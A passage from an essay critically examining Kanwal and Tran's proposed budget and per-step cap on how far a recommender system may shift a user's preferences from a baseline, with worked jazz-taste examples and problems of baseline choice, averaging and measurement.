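Kanwal and Tran start from the view that systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, and propose limits on the influence. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline policy. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time *t*, then

the sum of Δₜ over the whole period ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every time *t*.

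*B* is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap. Suppose a viewer's taste for jazz would stay at 0.2 under the baseline, but her feed raises it to 0.3 in the first month and 0.4 in the second. The distances from the baseline are 0.1 and 0.2, which together use 0.3 of the budget. If her taste stays at 0.4, every further month uses another 0.2. A lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed budget, however much she welcomes it. The rule can also miss influence because it compares averages. A feed that was equally likely to raise her taste to 0.4 or lower it to 0 would leave her expected taste at 0.2 and use none of the budget.

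The result depends heavily on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave to context. They suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational ones. An app that teaches people to hear jazz has a large influence compared with no app, but perhaps none compared with a good teacher. Even "no intervention" is hard to define for a recommender, because it has to show something. The 2022 method for estimating preference shifts from logs used a random feed, which may itself change people.

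Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction. If the scroller is already compulsive, an app that leaves her alone uses none of its budget, while an app that helps her stop may exceed it. Someone who wants a better baseline for her must first decide how her preferences ought to develop.

They combine this rule with other constraints. One requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, doesn't reject what happened to her, but the converted Bob would pass that test. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors that shape her preferences, which is easier to apply, at least where the facts are clear. An app that falsely persuades the viewer that jazz cures insomnia would violate this constraint, even if she ends up loving the music.

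Applying the budget also requires a way to measure preferences. When nobody can observe them directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people would choose in a fixed situation. An app could do this by offering everyone the same menu of videos. But like the 2022 method, this would count anything that changes a viewer's choices as a change in her preferences, so even a lesson in following a tune would use up some of the budget.
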